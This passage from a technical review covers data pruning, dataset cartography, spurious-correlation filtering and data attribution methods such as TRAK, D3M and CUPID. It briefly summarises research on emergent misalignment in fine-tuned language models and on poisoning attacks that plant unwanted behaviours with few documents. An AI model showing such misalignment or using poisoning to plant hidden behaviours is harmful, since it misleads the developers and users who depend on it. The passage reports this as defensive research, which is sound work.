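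*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by filtering. RoBERTa reached 76.8% validation accuracy when trained on a third of WinoGrande's unfiltered training data selected by AFLite, compared with 79.7% when trained on all the data and 73.3% on a random third. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection of similar questions, it scored 86.6% with the AFLite third, slightly above the 86.0% with all the data.

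Predictable examples can be good ones. AFLite removed an SNLI pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." The label, entailment, is correct, and a person would also find the example easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard genuinely easy examples along with those that contain artefacts.

### Dataset cartography

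Swayamdipta and colleagues sort examples by how a model's predictions change during training. After each epoch, they record the probability the model gives to the correct label. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation over all epochs. Dynamic uncertainty instead takes the standard deviation within short windows of epochs and averages the results.

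Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset with three regions:

- Easy to learn: high confidence and low variability. Most examples are here.
- Hard to learn: low confidence and low variability. The model keeps getting these wrong.
- Ambiguous: high variability.

For instance, probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 over five epochs have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.26, which makes the example ambiguous. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the example is hard to learn.

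The hard region contains many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues used confidence alone to flag about 15,000 SNLI pairs as suspicious, then checked 50 of them by hand. They judged 76% of this sample mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of 50 unflagged pairs.

They then trained RoBERTa on a third of each dataset. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary held-out data, then on an OOD test set.

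| Training set | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 79.7% / 86.0% | 92.0% / 61.8% | 90.2% / 65.0% | 93.7% / 81.7% |
| Random third | 73.3% / 85.6% | 91.3% / 60.4% | 89.8% / 64.6% | 92.7% / 78.3% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% / 87.2% | 91.8% / 62.0% | 89.5% / 65.3% | 93.3% / 83.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% / 87.6% | 92.2% / 63.5% | 90.1% / 66.9% | 93.8% / 83.9% |

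The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On all four datasets, training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave the best OOD accuracy, 1.6 to 2.2 points above training on everything, and in-distribution accuracy fell by at most one point. These modest gains didn't require knowing what the shortcuts were. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs rather than averages, so they are probably a little high.

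Ambiguous examples alone are not enough when the subset is small. Training on the most ambiguous examples worked well with 25% or more of WinoGrande, but with 17% or less the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples let the model learn again, and its in-distribution accuracy then beat that of a model trained on a random subset, though its OOD accuracy did not. The failure without easy examples resembles the collapse on very small subsets of hard images, and is a reason to keep some easy examples.

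### Filtering by single features

AFLite and cartography don't reveal which clues they remove. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, instead start from a list of features that should not determine the label. It includes every word and two-word phrase, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a model that sees only the hypothesis. For each feature x and label l, they calculate how far the data depart from an even split between the labels:

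$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂(l | x) is the share of them with label l, and p₀ is 1/3 for three labels. For "nobody", Serrano and colleagues' counts give a share of 2,368/2,381, or 0.995, and a z-score of 68.4. A word that occurs in only three pairs, all of them contradictions, has a z-score of 2.4, because three pairs are weak evidence of a pattern.

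The filter builds a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it finds the 20 features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that contains one of the 20 features for its own label. While "nobody" is one of the 20 features for contradiction, for example, the filter rejects contradictions containing "nobody" but could still accept entailments containing it.

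Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write new sentence pairs, which they filtered in the same way. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, another language model, on the SNLI test set and on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training set | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered original | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
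| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |

Filtering alone removed more than three quarters of SNLI and lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points, with almost no gain on the hard examples. The smaller size of the filtered set may have cancelled out a benefit. A comparison with a random subset of 127,000 pairs would have shown this, but Wu and colleagues did not include one here. Most of the improvement came from adding data.

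### Can balancing go too far?

The z-score treats every link between a single word and a label as a fault in the dataset. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this approach removes too little, and that taking it to its conclusion would remove too much.

Filtering on single words removes too little because shortcuts can use combinations of words. Suppose a dataset of film reviews contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive examples, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the four phrases. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good".

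Balancing combinations as well would fix this, but it can destroy the pattern the model is supposed to learn. Consider a task where the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the label, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs means giving each pair both labels equally often, so the inputs no longer predict the label at all. The same happens to any text dataset if one balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest document.

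Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a happy medium would be desirable. When a text leaves things out, people rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less.

The argument is convincing against removing *every* correlation, but practical filters remove far fewer. AFLite has a threshold and a target size, and cartography keeps a fixed share of the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where developers want to avoid default assumptions. Their objection about default assumptions also seems weaker for a pretrained model, which has learned most of its general knowledge before it sees the filtered dataset. Developers still have to decide which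 correlations are harmful, and they can't determine this from a predictability score.

One of their alternatives is to train on far fewer labelled examples, so that a model has less opportunity to pick up artefacts. Liu and colleagues' results give this limited support. When they phrased the task as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, fine-tuning on few examples gave better average robustness than standard fine-tuning, but for natural language inference the advantage had essentially disappeared by about 1,000 examples.

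### When the bias outlasts the correlation

Balancing words across labels may not change the model much, even when it succeeds. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples so that thousands of words became less predictive of any label. The average imbalance fell from 0.154 to 0.047 across 4,386 words in QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, and from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI.

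They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples whose label is the usual one for a word they contain with its accuracy on examples with an unusual label. A model without the bias should do equally well on both. On SNLI and QQP, the models still did better on examples with the usual label. For SNLI, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below one in a trillion. Small networks trained from scratch on the same data were also biased, so pretraining can't fully explain the bias.

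Reweighting raised the average imbalance of a sample of two-word phrases from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI, and also raised it on the two other datasets. A model could therefore relearn a word's bias through the phrases that contain it, as Schwartz and Stanovsky's example suggests. Unusual examples also remain few and repetitive no matter how much weight they get.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training distribution may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. This suggests that pruning may not be enough either, but it doesn't settle the question. They reweighted examples instead of deleting them, and reweighting can have little lasting effect on a model that fits all its training data. Much of the imbalance in SNLI also remained after reweighting. Their test also measures how certain it is that some bias exists rather than how large the bias is, so the bias may have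 shrunk considerably.

### Newer and larger language models

In 2022, cleaner data already seemed to help better models less. Across five difficult test sets, Wu and colleagues' filtered and generated data improved the smaller version of RoBERTa by 2.3 points on average, the larger version by 1.2, and ALBERT-xxlarge, another strong model of the time, by 1.1.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested a similar idea on GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then fine-tuned it again after replacing up to 500 pairs per label with harder ones. Choosing the pairs on which the model's predictions had the highest entropy raised average accuracy on six difficult OOD test sets from 59.6% to 61.1%. Choosing pairs that the model misclassified did not help. Stacey and colleagues inspected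 50 pairs of each kind and found labelling errors in 54% of the misclassified pairs and 24% of the high-entropy ones, compared with 4% in the original data.

Most of the average gain comes from one test set about causes and effects, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points. On the other five test sets, the average gain was about 0.2 points.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the difficult sets by more than the choice of examples could recover. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on these sets before fine-tuning. Training on SNLI lowered its score by 5.1 points, and using high-entropy examples recovered only 1.5 of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11 points from fine-tuning. A developer who cares mainly about OOD accuracy may therefore do better to prompt a large model than to fine-tune it on a filtered dataset.

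Training on a small subset of hard examples remains risky with newer models. In the language experiments by Du and colleagues, training on the hardest-to-learn examples stopped being competitive when the subset shrank to about 30% of the data. Models trained on smaller subsets did about as well as guessing or always giving the most common answer.

The choice of model now matters far more on these tests than the choice of examples. DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest models of RoBERTa's type, averaged 48.4% on Stacey and colleagues' six difficult test sets after training on all 550,000 SNLI pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored 11 points higher after training on only 10,000 unfiltered pairs.

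## Removing the examples that data attribution blames

EL2N, AFLite and dataset cartography score an example by how well a model predicts it. Data attribution instead estimates how the model's output on a particular test example would change if a training example were absent. The effect of a training example can differ from one test example to another. A training photograph of a landbird in a forest may help a model recognise other landbirds, but also make it more likely to mislabel a waterbird in a forest. A developer who can estimate both effects can remove the photographs that do the most harm where the model performs worst.

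Let f(z; S) be the model's output on test example z after training on the dataset S. The attribution of training example i is

$$\tau(z)_i = f(z; S) - f(z; S \setminus \{i\})$$

The output is usually a margin, which is higher when the model scores the correct class further above the others, so a positive attribution means the training example helps. Measuring attributions directly takes one extra training run per training example, or 4,795 runs for Waterbirds. Even that may not be enough, because two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of removing one photograph.

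### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the attribution without retraining. It treats removal as a small reduction in the example's weight in the loss, and uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would respond:

$$\tau(z)_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The last factor is the direction in which the training example pulls the parameters. The inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves, converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The first gradient converts that change into a change in the output.

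Suppose a model's only parameter is its estimate of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number is half the squared error. The trained value is 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so with four examples, removing 10 is estimated to lower the mean by 6/4 = 1.5. Removing it actually lowers the mean by 2, from 4 to 2. The approximation error shrinks as the dataset grows, because each example has less weight.

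The approximation works well for linear and logistic regression but often fails for deep networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss is bowl-shaped, but a network's loss has a far more complicated shape. The Hessian is also too large to invert directly. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than 600 trillion entries.

### Linear datamodels

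Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated attributions from a very large number of real training runs. Their procedure for one test image has three steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. Record each model's margin on the test image.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present.

The regression has one coefficient per training image, and that coefficient is the image's attribution. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, since a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the training set. The same pool of models works for every test image, so only the regression has to be repeated for each one.

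"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, then fitted linear models that predict the margin on each test image from which training images were included. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of models trained on those halves. The linear models' coefficients also identified training images that particular predictions depended on. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen for that test image (less than 0.4% of the training set) was enough to make the model misclassify it.

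Each small network took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so training the whole pool took about a week. The same approach would be impractical for a network that takes a day to train.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduced the cost by approximating the network with a logistic regression, for which a good attribution formula already existed. The method has five steps:

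1. Treat the trained network as linear in its parameters, at least for small changes. Each example's gradient then plays the part of its input features.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix. This compresses millions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are.
3. Apply the formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
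4. Repeat with several models trained on random subsets, and average.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, to remove noise.

If g(z) is the compressed gradient of the test example, g_i that of training example i, and p_i the model's probability for that training example's label, the formula in the third step is

$$\tau(z)_i = g(z)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j g_j g_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)$$

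The last factor, 1 − p_i, is closely related to the difficulty score EL2N. With two classes, EL2N is exactly √2 times this factor when both are computed from the same model. The rest of the formula accounts for whether a hard example helps or harms a particular prediction, which EL2N does not measure.

To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of each dataset. They predicted each model's output by adding up the attributions of the examples in its half, then calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

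### D3M: removing what harms the worst groups

D3M, the method that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses these attributions to raise worst-group accuracy. It needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data:

1. Use TRAK to estimate the attribution of every training example for every validation example.
2. Average these attributions within each validation group g, which gives each training example i one value τ(g)_i per group.
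3. Combine the group values into a single score, with more weight on groups where the model has a high loss ℓ_g.
4. Remove every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest with ERM.

The score in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g \exp(\ell_g)\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} \exp(\ell_g)}$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. The exponentials of these losses are 1.22 and 3.32, which normalize to weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training example with an attribution of +0.4 for the first group and −0.3 for the second scores 0.27 × 0.4 − 0.73 × 0.3 = −0.11, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, it would have scored +0.05 and D3M would have kept it.

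Putting all the weight on the worst group would be a mistake if the model did badly on several groups. In principle, linear programming could also be used to search for the subset with the best predicted worst-group performance. The research team's blog post, *D3M*, reports that this approach was unstable and highly sensitive to errors in the attributions.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CelebA-Age, the task is to classify the people in CelebA portraits as young or old. Young women and old men outnumber old women and young men by four to one, which makes gender a spurious feature. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only a network's last layer on a group-balanced subset of the validation data.

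| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Group balancing | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group reweighting | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
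| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

D3M used less information about the groups than group balancing did, but beat it on all four tasks. Its advantage was largest on CelebA-Age and MultiNLI, and only 1.7 points on the other two. Some of the competing methods may have been poorly tuned, though. Group DRO scored 72.5% on Waterbirds in this comparison, but Idrissi and colleagues tuned it on a larger network and got 87.1%, about the same as D3M's score.

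On CelebA-Age, balancing discards 30,000 of the 40,000 examples in the large groups. Jain and colleagues write that D3M had to remove only 10,000, but also that it removed 2.4 times fewer examples than balancing, which would mean 12,500. Zewe's MIT news article, *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, gives the difference as about 20,000, which fits the figure of 10,000. The two counts may describe different things, because removing every example with a negative score discards slightly more than the best number. Either way, D3M removed at least a fifth of the training set.

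Keeping more data probably helped the other groups too. On CelebA-Age, the mean of the four group accuracies was 78.0% with ERM, 81.1% with D3M and 77.6% with group balancing. This mean weights every group equally, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell on data with the groups in their original training proportions.

### What D3M removed

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's annotations for features such as hair colour and eyebrows to describe the examples with negative scores. The subpopulations that were most harmful on average included young people with grey hair, and old people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. Random samples from these subpopulations contained many labelling errors.

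Wrong age labels would explain why such examples do harm, but the error Jain and colleagues mention is confusing platinum blond with grey hair. If this error occurs only in the hair annotation, it can't have misled the age classifier, which never sees that annotation. So it's unclear how much of D3M's gain comes from removing wrong age labels and how much from weakening the link between age and gender.

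A developer could use such descriptions to remove whole subpopulations instead of individual examples. When Jain and colleagues removed the five subpopulations with the lowest average scores, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. Removing examples by individual score raised it to 75.6%. Removing whole subpopulations is easier to explain and check, but it also discards helpful examples that share a description with harmful ones.

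### Finding the groups automatically

A variant called Auto-D3M needs no group labels. It assumes that predictions for a neglected group, such as waterbirds on land, depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest of the class, such as waterbirds on water. For each class, the method puts each validation example's attributions in one row of a matrix and finds the first principal component, the direction in which the rows differ most. It then splits the validation examples by their position along this direction and treats the two parts as groups.

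Auto-D3M matched D3M on CelebA-Age but was about six points worse on Waterbirds and on CelebA's hair-colour task. It still relies on some human judgement. Jain and colleagues set the size of the worse-performing part at 35% of each class, and for MultiNLI they inspected the components and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation. Zewe also reports that finding unknown groups would take some intuition about where to look.

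Jain and colleagues then applied the method to ImageNet, which has no predefined groups. The first principal component separated photographs of tench (a fish) with a person from those without one, and cooked cauliflower from uncooked. For the D3M column below, people assigned the validation images to groups by hand.

| Class and difficult group | ERM | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf with a red coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
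| Tench with a person | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Uncooked cauliflower | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry not on a plate | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points in every case. Each class has only 50 test images, so the small gain for tench with Auto-D3M may be due to chance, but the 30-point gain for red wolves with D3M probably isn't.

### CUPID: attribution for robots

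When a robot learns by imitation, the training loss measures how closely it copies a person's actions, not whether it completes the task. A demonstration can be easy to copy and still teach a strategy that fails. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each demonstration's effect on the robot's success.

They first let the trained robot attempt the task, then give each attempt r a return R(r) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. Let ψ be the influence of one demonstrated step, with state s and action a, on the log-probability of an action a′ that the robot took in state s′. The score of a demonstration ξ is

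$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{R(r)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in r}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in \xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where H is the number of steps in an attempt. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed attempts more likely score low, and CUPID removes those with the lowest scores.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and repositioned first. The robot learned only to slide. Agia and colleagues then changed how the mass was distributed inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see. This made sliding unreliable, and every attempt failed. When trained on demonstrations curated by CUPID, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts, about as well as with demonstrations chosen by someone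 who knew which strategy was robust.

Methods that select demonstrations by quality did not restore the robust strategy. People's movements varied more when they picked up the bin, so these methods rated those demonstrations as worse.

In another task, the background colour was a spurious feature. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. In tests with the colour linked to horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, making that book fall. Curation raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%.

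Each result comes from 25 attempts, so one attempt counts for four percentage points, but the gains are far larger. They show that attribution can adapt a dataset to a hidden shift if the developer can observe failures under that shift. The data must also already contain the robust strategy, because pruning can't add it.

Removing demonstrations does not always help. In simulations, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance on one task, but on another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

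### Accuracy and cost of the estimates

TRAK takes much less computation than datamodels, but Jain and colleagues still trained 100 models on half of the data each, which is about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs. Reusing one network and changing only its last layer takes less. GSR, one of the methods compared in *ProME* (2026), does this and uses influence scores to reweight examples instead of deleting them.

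TRAK's estimates can also be poor. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.25 for earlier methods and 0.96 for MAGIC. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, earlier methods did no better than guessing, while MAGIC reached 0.97.

This test is harder than Park and colleagues' because it removes much less data and concerns one training run, with all randomness fixed, instead of the average over many runs. D3M averages over a validation group and 100 models, so many of the errors probably cancel. But D3M also removes a large, carefully chosen part of the data, and accurate predictions for random 1% subsets don't guarantee accurate predictions for this kind of removal.

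MAGIC avoids the approximations in TRAK by differentiating through every step of training, which takes about as much compute as another training run. It needs one such pass for each prediction, but Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single pass can also compute the attributions for any weighted sum of predictions. D3M's score is such a sum once the group losses are known. In principle, one pass could therefore replace D3M's 100 models, though the developer would need a few passes to average over several training runs.

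Auto-D3M is harder to speed up because it finds the groups using separate attributions for each validation example. Chen and colleagues propose ways to estimate all these attributions from a limited number of passes. Their methods beat the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

### When the effects do not add up

D3M, CUPID and datamodels all assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails for near-duplicates, because removing one has little effect while the others remain.

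Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of examples. The correction is large when two examples push the model's parameters in directions that affect the target loss in the same way. Suppose k similar examples each raise the loss on a poorly served group by 0.01, and the correction comes to 0.0001 × k². The predicted benefit of removing all k is then

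$$0.01k - 0.0001k^2$$

Removing 50 examples lowers the loss by 0.25. Removing 100 brings no benefit, although the simple sum predicts an improvement of 1. Overlap of this kind could be one reason removing every example with a negative score overshoots in D3M.

In tests on six dataset-model combinations, the corrected estimates tracked the results of real retraining substantially better than simple sums did. The correction matters even more when a developer uses attribution to choose which examples to *add*, because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. In small experiments, selection by simple influence picked examples from only a few classes and did worse than random selection.

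*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the effect of removing a whole group of training examples from an image generator's data by making the trained model unlearn the group. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining. The method suits a developer who already has a few candidate groups, such as "young people with grey hair", but it doesn't find them.

### Dependence on the validation data

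Attribution can only protect groups that appear in the validation data. If no validation image shows a waterbird on land, D3M's score does not reflect how much a training image harms the model's performance on such images. If a group has very few validation examples, its average is noisy, and D3M may remove training examples because of quirks in a handful of images. Waterbirds is unusually favourable in this respect, with 133 waterbirds on land in its validation set and only 56 in its training set.

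The validation group also has to resemble the group the model will be used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested group robustness methods after changing the makeup of the minority group, for example the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on that dataset. D3M seems to face the same risk, since it selects training data to suit the particular species in its validation set.

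### Language models

Researchers have so far used attribution in language models mainly to choose data for particular abilities or to remove data that cause unwanted behaviour. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024) used datamodels to select pretraining text that would help with a set of target tasks. Models trained on this text performed as well as models trained with twice the computation on text from other selection methods. They also improved on tasks outside the target set.

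Results for fine-tuning are less consistent. Heo and colleagues selected instruction data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selection by ordinary influence, which ignores overlap between examples, did worse than random selection. Their corrected version, which accounts for overlap, beat random selection and gave the best results on five of seven tasks.

*Concept Influence* (2026) applies attribution to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more broadly. Removing the examples with the highest attributions substantially reduced this behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model behave worse than training on the full mixture of good and bad data.

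Simpler filters, which score a text by how strongly it activates a direction inside the model linked to the bad behaviour, became much less reliable when the training examples came from an unfamiliar domain. On mathematics problems, they sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, while influence-based scores stayed more reliable. This result supports using attribution to find harmful examples in new kinds of text. It doesn't show that a model trained on the filtered text would handle new kinds of questions better, because the shift was in the data being filtered rather than in the test data.

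## Experiments on whether a few examples cause a shortcut

Data attribution traces individual errors to the training examples behind them. Some researchers make a bolder claim: a whole shortcut can come from a handful of examples, so removing very little data would get rid of it. This could mean either of two things:

- A few examples are enough to create a shortcut where there was none.
- When thousands of examples contain a spurious feature, only a few of them are responsible for the model's reliance on it.

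Evidence that a few examples are enough to create a shortcut can count against the claim that removing a few examples will eliminate it. In Waterbirds, 4,555 training images show a bird on its usual background. If any 50 of them were enough to create the shortcut, removing 50 would change nothing, because 4,505 would remain. Removing a few examples can only work if they differ from the rest in a way that affects whether the model learns the shortcut.

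### A link learned from one to three images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested the first claim on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each dataset has 50,000 or 60,000 training images. In each one, they chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to a few randomly chosen training images of that class and to no other training images. The pattern was either a small shape, such as a square in one corner, or random noise over the whole picture.

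They measured the strength of the link with a spurious score. Let f_c(x) be the predicted probability that test image x belongs to the target class c, and let x̃ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of the m test images for which the pattern raises this probability by more than a threshold ε:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_c(\tilde{x}_j) - f_c(x_j) > \varepsilon\big]$$

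With ten classes, they set ε to 0.1. Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 2% probability of being a zero, and adding the pattern raises this to 15%. The picture counts towards the score even if the network still labels it a seven.

Altering three training images with the strongest noise pattern raised the score significantly compared with altering none, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Three images are at most 0.006% of the training data.

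It took more examples to cause many outright errors. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from all the other classes, accuracy began to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (on CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all models), so testing on them alone would not have revealed the problem.

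The figure of one to three images also depends on the pattern. Patterns that changed the image more were easier to learn, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 between the size of the change and the average score. Simple fully connected networks could learn a small corner pattern from fewer than 100 images, but ResNets and VGG-16 barely learned it. VGG-16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than a ResNet-20 with 270,000, so larger networks were not always more vulnerable.

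Yang and colleagues also describe a case from earlier face recognition research. One training photograph showed Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier then rated any photograph with a pink background as more likely to show Blair.

### Natural backgrounds and poisoned text

To test natural features, Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and dim light. Each trial had four steps:

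1. Remove every training photograph with one context, such as autumn.
2. Put back a few of these photographs, all from one class, such as aeroplanes.
3. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on the result.
4. Count how many autumn test photographs of other objects the network labels as aeroplanes.

Ten photographs significantly increased such errors in five of nine trials. With 100 photographs, the increase was significant in every trial that used grass or dim light. Rare shortcuts can therefore arise from photographs as well as from artificial noise, although the effect of ten photographs varied with the class and context.

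These experiments made the shortcut unusually predictive, because the context or pattern never occurred with any other class. In Waterbirds, by contrast, 240 training images show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

Something similar happens in language models when an attacker corrupts some of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents could plant an unwanted behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so adding clean text did not dilute the effect of the poisoned documents.

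### Why the effect rises so quickly

Yang and colleagues explain the sudden effect with a linear regression that separates two classes, labelled −1 and 1. Each input has a core feature with signal strength c and noise variance σ_c². A share γ of the target class also has a spurious feature with signal strength s and noise variance σ_s². When γ is small and there is no regularisation, their equations imply that adding the spurious feature to an input shifts the model's output by approximately

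$$\Delta \approx \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\sigma_s^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + c^2}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has s² instead of c² in the last denominator, which appears to be a slip.)

The second factor is the spurious feature's signal-to-noise ratio. A pattern that is identical every time has almost no noise, so this ratio can be large enough to make up for a tiny γ. With a ratio of 500, c² = 1 and σ_c² = 0.5, solving the full equations gives a shift of 0.07 when 0.1% of the target class has the feature, 0.24 at 1% and 0.35 at 10%. Most of the shift at 10% is therefore already present at 1%.

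The last factor is larger when the core feature is noisier. If σ_c² is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the shift at 1% falls from 0.24 to 0.03, because a model that can classify well by the core feature gains little from the spurious one. All the examples are equally noisy in this calculation, but the result raises the question of whether the spurious feature matters more when it appears on examples that are individually hard.

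The theory also suggests that regularisation should help. In the experiments, adding a suitable amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random input noise lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy. Neither method fully prevented the network from learning the link.

### Deleting the examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the harmful examples after training might hope to remove their effect without retraining from scratch. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on networks trained with 3 to 100 noise-altered images. First, they continued training without those images for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. Second, they used influence functions to estimate how the parameters would have differed without those images, then adjusted them to match.

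Neither method changed the spurious scores much on any of the three datasets, even though the exact images to delete were known. Further training probably failed because none of the remaining images had the pattern, so nothing in them pushed the network to unlearn the association. The failure of influence functions is less surprising, since they are often inaccurate for deep networks.

Training a new network without the altered images avoids the problem, because it is the same as never having added them. To remove a rare shortcut, a developer should therefore prune the data before training the final model. The examples are still hard to find, because there may be only three among 60,000 images and they may not affect ordinary test accuracy.

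### The same line on hard and easy images

Yang and colleagues randomly chose which images to alter. Mulchandani and Kim instead tested whether it matters which images contain the spurious feature. They first trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and computed EL2N scores after the tenth epoch. Because no shortcut had been added yet, the scores mainly reflected how hard the core feature was to learn.

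They then drew a vertical line through the centre of 100 images from one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a network on the modified training set. At test time, they drew the same line on every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

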